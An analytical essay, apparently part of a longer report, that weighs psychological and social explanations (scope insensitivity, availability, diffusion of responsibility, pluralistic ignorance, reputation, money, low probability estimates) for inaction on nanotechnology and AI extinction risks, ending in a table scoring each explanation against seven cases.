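No single explanation is likely to cover all seven cases, because the people in them differed so much in what they knew. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so any explanation that assumes they knew of its risks fails for them. According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff understood that AI was dangerous and kept building it.

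### The size of the harm

People often respond to a large disaster about as strongly as to a small one, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people in two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were dying. Each of three groups read a different estimate of how many birds the covers would save.

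| Birds saved | People who answered | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The average was $8 higher for a hundred times as many birds, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that differences of the size they saw would be statistically significant only with at least twice as many respondents, so the number of birds may have had a slight effect. In a second experiment, one group offered an average of $144 to reduce the harm from small oil spills, and another offered $95 to reduce the harm from all spills, including large ones.

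Exxon commissioned the work after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. A survey of this kind might have helped decide how much the company owed, so Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the studies. Defenders of such surveys argue that careful design would remove many of the problems.

The pattern also appears when human lives are at stake. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a survey of reasoning errors published as a book chapter in 2008, describes a study of chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk of death was about 600 times larger, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

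In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), Slovic compares how people value lives to how they perceive brightness. Perceived brightness grows more slowly than physical intensity, roughly as the intensity raised to a power below 1. If feelings about deaths followed the same rule with a power of 0.5, a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would feel only 100 times as bad as one that killed 800,000, although it would kill 10,000 times as many (√10,000 = 100). Slovic calls this failure of large numbers to produce feeling "psychic numbing".

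One of his main pieces of evidence comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), in which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were, so respondents wanted eleven times as many lives for the same money. But the wider finding has not held up well. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports attempts to repeat two of the original studies. FORRT's replication database records the outcome as mixed, in an entry also titled *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. Three attempts to repeat the first study failed and found the opposite effect.

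Numbing may also depend on whether people can compare the options. In experiments that Slovic describes, people gave more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight when they saw only one of the two appeals. When they had to choose between helping one child and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

If scope insensitivity applies to AI, people should rate extinction as not much worse than far smaller harms. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did so, rating the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of job losses or misinformation. Scope insensitivity explains the behavior of nanomaterial makers poorly. A manager who does not measure the dust his technicians breathe is dealing with a few people he knows, so trouble grasping large numbers cannot explain his inaction.

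#### Whether people count the lost future

Extinction would also end humanity's future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people take this into account. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who devised the comparison, thought the second step was worse because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, but he expected most people to disagree.

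The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
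| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently thought first of the victims, and many considered the lost future only when something drew their attention to it. Of 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% chose the final step without any reminder. That belief may have led them to the cause, or they may have picked up the belief from the cause's other supporters.

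The result explains less about inaction than it seems to. A catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be reason enough to act. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and the average was 6.0 out of 7. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is a mistake to give little weight to people who might never exist.

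### Growth, memory and the thought of death

People tend to guess far too low when a quantity keeps doubling. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) showed this with three online experiments in the United States in March 2020. Participants learned how many people had the virus and how quickly the number was doubling, then predicted the next 15 days. They treated the growth as largely linear. If 1,000 infections double every three days, there are 32,000 after 15 days, but someone who adds another 1,000 every three days expects 6,000. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which adapted the experiment for politics students, Lammers's team reduced the error by taking people through the calculation in steps. People who got this help were also more willing to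 support social distancing.

AI researchers may have made a similar error. Their forecast date for human-level AI moved much closer between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, as it would if they had projected steady progress in a field that was speeding up. But it would also have moved if they had reasoned well and then learned something new from ChatGPT. Expecting AI progress to slow down is not a mistake in arithmetic either, because AI companies might run out of money or data, just as epidemics run out of people to infect.

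The dispute over self-replicating machines contradicts this explanation. Smalley understood that copies could make copies. He denied that anyone could build the first one.

#### Events nobody remembers

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky gives the example of flood insurance, which people refuse even when the government heavily subsidises it. People who live on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may underestimate the risk of one.

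Concern should then rise after a striking event, and public opinion on both technologies fits this. Nanotechnology had no well-known accident and caused little worry. American awareness of the risk of extinction by AI reached its highest measured level in the summer of the break-in at Hugging Face, although it was already rising. AI researchers fit less well, because their median estimate of the risk doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys without any comparable incident.

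People who know little about a technology can make a related error, letting one general feeling about it determine both how useful and how dangerous they think it is. Yudkowsky gives his own history as an example. He had expected greater benefits from AI than from biotechnology or nanotechnology, and AI gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he still expected those benefits but feared AI more than the other two. The Swedish engineers who spoke of their nanomaterials with affection may have made the same error, though nobody tested whether their affection made them see less danger.

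#### Avoiding the subject of death

Extinction is also unpleasant to think about. People hold conclusions they dislike to a higher standard of proof, and Yudkowsky suggests that they may search harder for reasons humanity will survive than for reasons it will not. If so, we would expect them to give very low estimates of the risk or refuse to discuss it.

They do neither when a researcher asks. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of Americans how likely humanity was to die out within 100 years (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*). The median answer was 5%, and about three-quarters were 1% or more. In an October 2026 poll, a third of Americans said AI created a high risk of extinction. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues also counted against this explanation.

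A person could still give a pollster a number and then avoid thinking about it. A news site could test this by randomly showing readers one of two versions of an article about AI escaping human control, only one of which mentions deaths, and recording how many stop reading at that point.

### What one person can change

People who care about a risk may do nothing because they think they cannot affect it. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, 92% said yes. But when another group rated who could do so, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0, the lowest of the six types of actor listed.

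If this belief holds people back, they should act once someone gives them a step that clearly works. Voters did so in November 2026, when they could limit data centres by marking a ballot. The belief is also common in workplaces. Programmers who notice ethical problems often lack the power to fix them, and managers of nanomaterial companies mostly blamed obstacles outside their organisations. It explains less about the heads of AI companies, who have more influence over the technology than almost anyone and have kept developing it. But even they say that their rivals limit what they can do.

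People who think they have little influence may be right or wrong. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including people who did nothing to lower it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. The value of one person's contribution can also depend on how many others contribute. Suppose a senator will support a safety bill if 500 constituents write to her, and Dana is considering writing. Her letter will achieve nothing if 40 other people write, but it will win the senator's support if 499 do. To judge whether her letter will matter, Dana has to guess how many other people will write.

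### How an informed workplace stays quiet

Employees face the same problem, and they can also see how their colleagues behave. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which Latané and Darley let smoke drift under the door of a room. A person alone reported it 75% of the time. With three people in the room, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, at least one would have done so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). When the other two people secretly worked for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time.

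Psychologists usually give two causes. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person expects somebody else to deal with the problem. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their alarm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The participants were not simply selfish, because the smoke threatened them too.

These were brief emergencies with one obvious remedy, so they are only a rough guide to how people respond to a risk that builds up over years. But an engineer who notices that her company has cut short a safety test could easily fall into either pattern. She might assume that the safety team will object, while the safety team assumes that the engineers would have reported anything serious. Or she might see that nobody in a meeting looks worried and decide that she has misunderstood the test.

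#### Making one person responsible

The psychologist Robert Cialdini advises anyone who needs help in an emergency to ask one specific bystander. A company does something similar when it appoints a safety officer. In the 2006 survey of nanomaterial workplaces, organisations that already had safety staff were much more likely to take precautions with nanomaterials. This fits diffusion of responsibility, although safety officers also bring skills and a budget. The explanation also fits the AI researchers who told Gates that companies or governments would keep the technology under control. It does not fit the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because they were already responsible for the problem as part of their job.

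#### Waiting for others to speak

People who privately agree may all stay silent if each will speak only after enough others have. Suppose eight of the ten engineers working on a model think it is too dangerous to release, but each will say so only after three colleagues have. Nobody starts, so a manager who judges by what he hears concludes that nobody is worried. If a ninth engineer resigns and publishes a warning, the eight still say nothing, because only one colleague has spoken.

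An open letter can solve this. The organisers collect signatures in private and promise to publish only if at least four people sign. All eight can then sign, because each knows that if her name appears, at least three others will appear with it.

In a real workplace, people differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose the first of the eight engineers needs one other voice, the second needs two, and so on up to eight. The public resignation now prompts the first to speak, which makes two voices and prompts the second, and so on until all eight have spoken. But if the second engineer is on leave that week, only the first speaks, because the third needs three voices and has heard two. The engineers in the office are equally worried in both cases, so outsiders who count public critics could be badly wrong about how many employees agree with those critics.

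The eight may be silent because they think their colleagues are unworried, which would be pluralistic ignorance, or because they know their colleagues are worried but feel safer staying silent like everyone else. An anonymous staff survey could show which reason applies. If staff learned from it that eight of the ten were worried and then began to talk, they had misjudged one another. If they stayed silent, they were probably afraid of the consequences.

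To demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, a researcher needs to know how many employees are worried and their colleagues' estimates of that number. Nobody appears to have published both figures for an AI company. The mass statement of July 2026 is weak evidence that employees had misjudged one another, because signing it carried little risk.

#### Knowing and not talking about it

In *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard describes a Norwegian community during an unusually warm winter. People there knew about climate change and many found it troubling, but they seldom raised it in conversation or in local politics. Norgaard argues that the silence was collective, and that unwritten rules about what to discuss and which feelings to show let people keep what they knew apart from their daily lives.

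Collective avoidance differs from pluralistic ignorance because everyone may already know what the others know, in which case staff would learn nothing new from a survey. If someone mentioned extinction at lunch in a workplace where this happened, colleagues who agreed with her might joke or change the subject. The closest match among the cases is the researchers who reportedly expect AI to surpass people at everything but live as before, though that is one academic's impression of his field. By 2026, employees of the leading AI companies were arguing openly about the danger, which is hard to reconcile with collective avoidance. Norgaard's evidence also comes from a single community, and people sometimes stop discussing a subject because they have nothing new to say about it.

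### Reputation and money

An engineer may keep quiet to protect her professional reputation even if she knows that her colleagues share her worry. She may fear being classed with cranks, as many nanoscientists did during the dispute over grey goo, when boundary-work made self-replicating machines a disreputable subject. AI researchers who remembered the broken promises of earlier decades had a similar reason to avoid predictions.

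If people stay silent to protect their reputations, they should express more concern in an anonymous survey than under their own names, and speak more freely once respected colleagues have spoken. Researchers could test the first prediction by asking two random groups the same questions and telling only one that its answers will appear with names attached. Reputation can no longer explain much of the silence at the leading AI companies, where some of the most senior scientists have warned of catastrophe. In some teams, signing a public warning may now be less awkward than not signing it.

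Financial interest could lead people who earn money from a technology to believe that it is safe, or to keep quiet about risks they know of. The evidence on these two effects differs.

The cases mostly count against the first explanation, that income shapes belief. Nanoscientists worried more than the public about health and pollution, which would not be expected if income had that strong an effect. AI researchers in industry were about as likely as those in universities to name existential risk as their main worry, and founders of AI companies have signed warnings about their own products. Smalley's chemical objections to assemblers were already circulating before the national funding programme existed.

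The evidence that money keeps people quiet is better than the evidence that it distorts their beliefs. Departing OpenAI employees could allegedly lose millions of dollars in equity by criticising the company, and a manufacturer of nanomaterials gains nothing by volunteering worrying data to a regulator. Researchers could tell the two effects apart by comparing what people say in private with what they say in public, since a distorted belief would show up in both.

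### Reasons that may be good ones

Many people who do nothing say that a catastrophe is unlikely. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, and 71% of participants set a threshold above their own estimate. In China, the median threshold was 40% and the median estimate 15%. By their own standards, most participants in both countries were right not to make preventing extinction the highest priority.

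A low estimate of the risk also fits the physicists who told Bill Joy that assemblers were far off and many of the organisations that saw no special danger in their nanomaterials. It does not fit Evan Hubinger, who thinks AI could well kill everyone and still works at Anthropic.

How far to trust a low probability estimate depends on where it came from. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people gave odds of at least a million to one that certain answers were correct, and one in ten of those answers was wrong. The physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when a colleague proposed that a fission chain reaction could power a bomb. Anyone who calls runaway AI impossible without basing that on a tested model should probably be less sure. Yudkowsky warns readers not to apply this caution only to their opponents. It applies equally to predictions that everyone will die, including the one in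 the title of his later book.

#### More pressing problems

A person can think a risk is real and still put other problems first. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Many respondents must have ranked extinction near the top and many near the bottom, because the standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, larger than the 2.29 that an even spread from first to last would produce.

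The question format also matters a great deal. When the team's earlier survey offered no alternatives, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority". The ranking is consistent with the responses of the AI researchers who named misinformation as their chief worry and the voters who put the cost of living ahead of AI. Nanomaterial companies are an exception, at least by their own account, since few of them blamed cost or low priority.

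#### Distrust of the people giving the warning

Listeners often have to judge a warning by its source, because they cannot check the chemistry of assemblers or the behaviour of an unreleased AI model. One expert did this by dismissing the people pursuing assemblers as "a fan club", and some AI researchers did it by objecting that organisations linked to effective altruism had helped fund a survey about extinction.

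Distrust does not explain much of the American public's non-engagement in 2026. Most told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but most were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who distrusts an executive may ignore his warning, but she may also be more afraid of what he is building. An experimenter could test how distrust affects people's responses by randomly assigning them to read the same warning attributed to an executive, an academic or a government inspector.

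### Telling reasons from biases

If a stated reason decides someone's view, changing the reason should change the view. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely a disaster that would kill a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made them set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. More of them also thought extinction was likely enough to be the top priority. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they favoured preventing extinction only slightly more than the others did (0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3), and the difference could be due to chance.

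In another experiment, with 568 people, half took a 10 to 15 minute course on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. By that method, a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people counts the same as 400 million certain deaths. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% among people who took the course and 12% among those who didn't, but the two groups had the same priorities.

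Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and owe little to the probabilities they state. Their data give some reason to doubt that priorities are relatively fixed. Participants given no special instruction slightly favoured extinction in the first experiment (+0.54) and slightly favoured the other issues in the second (−0.68), two months later. The samples may have differed, but so did the preceding questions, and opinions that shift so easily seem weakly held. Participants may also have had reasons for their priorities that the researchers did not measure, such as a duty to relieve present suffering.

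The same approach would work for AI researchers. In 2022 many told Gates that they were unworried because advanced AI was far away, and by 2024 researchers expected it much sooner. Gates could interview the same people again. If a researcher who had said "too far off" is now concerned, she was probably reasoning from the date. If she now expects advanced AI within twenty years but is just as calm, and says that companies will test it properly, the date may never have mattered much to her. She could have held both reasons all along, so this would not prove bias, but it would be a good time to ask what evidence would change her mind.

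None of this can show whether a danger is real. A chemist who rejects assemblers to protect his grant could still be right about the chemistry, and a campaigner who enjoys predicting disaster could still be right about AI. Yudkowsky therefore advises people to deal with an opponent's factual errors before discussing his psychology.

### The explanations and the seven cases

In the table, "supported" means some evidence from a case fits the explanation, even if that evidence is weak or also fits other explanations. "Contradicted" means the main evidence is against the explanation being true of most people in that case. "Untested" means nobody has collected evidence that would show whether the explanation is true. A dash means the explanation could not apply to that case. Financial interest has two rows because its effects on belief and on speech differ.

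| Explanation | Public and nanotechnology | Dispute over self-replicating machines | Makers of nanomaterials | AI researchers | Public and AI | Employees of AI companies | Attempts to raise awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to the size of a harm | contradicted | untested | – | untested | supported | untested | supported |
| Misjudging exponential growth | – | contradicted | – | untested | untested | untested | untested |
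| No example to remember | supported | untested | untested | contradicted | supported | untested | untested |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | contradicted | untested | untested | untested | contradicted | untested | contradicted |
| Little power to change the outcome, felt or real | contradicted | untested | supported | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Diffusion of responsibility | contradicted | untested | supported | supported | untested | untested | untested |
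| Pluralistic ignorance | contradicted | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Collective avoidance | contradicted | contradicted | untested | supported | untested | contradicted | untested |
| Professional reputation | – | supported | untested | supported | – | contradicted | – |
| Financial interest makes people believe the risk is small | – | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted | – | contradicted | – |
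| Financial interest keeps people quiet | – | supported | supported | untested | – | supported | – |
| Low probability assigned to the risk | contradicted | supported | supported | supported | supported | untested | supported |
| More pressing problems | contradicted | untested | contradicted | supported | supported | untested | supported |
| Distrust of those giving the warning | contradicted | supported | untested | supported | contradicted | untested | untested |
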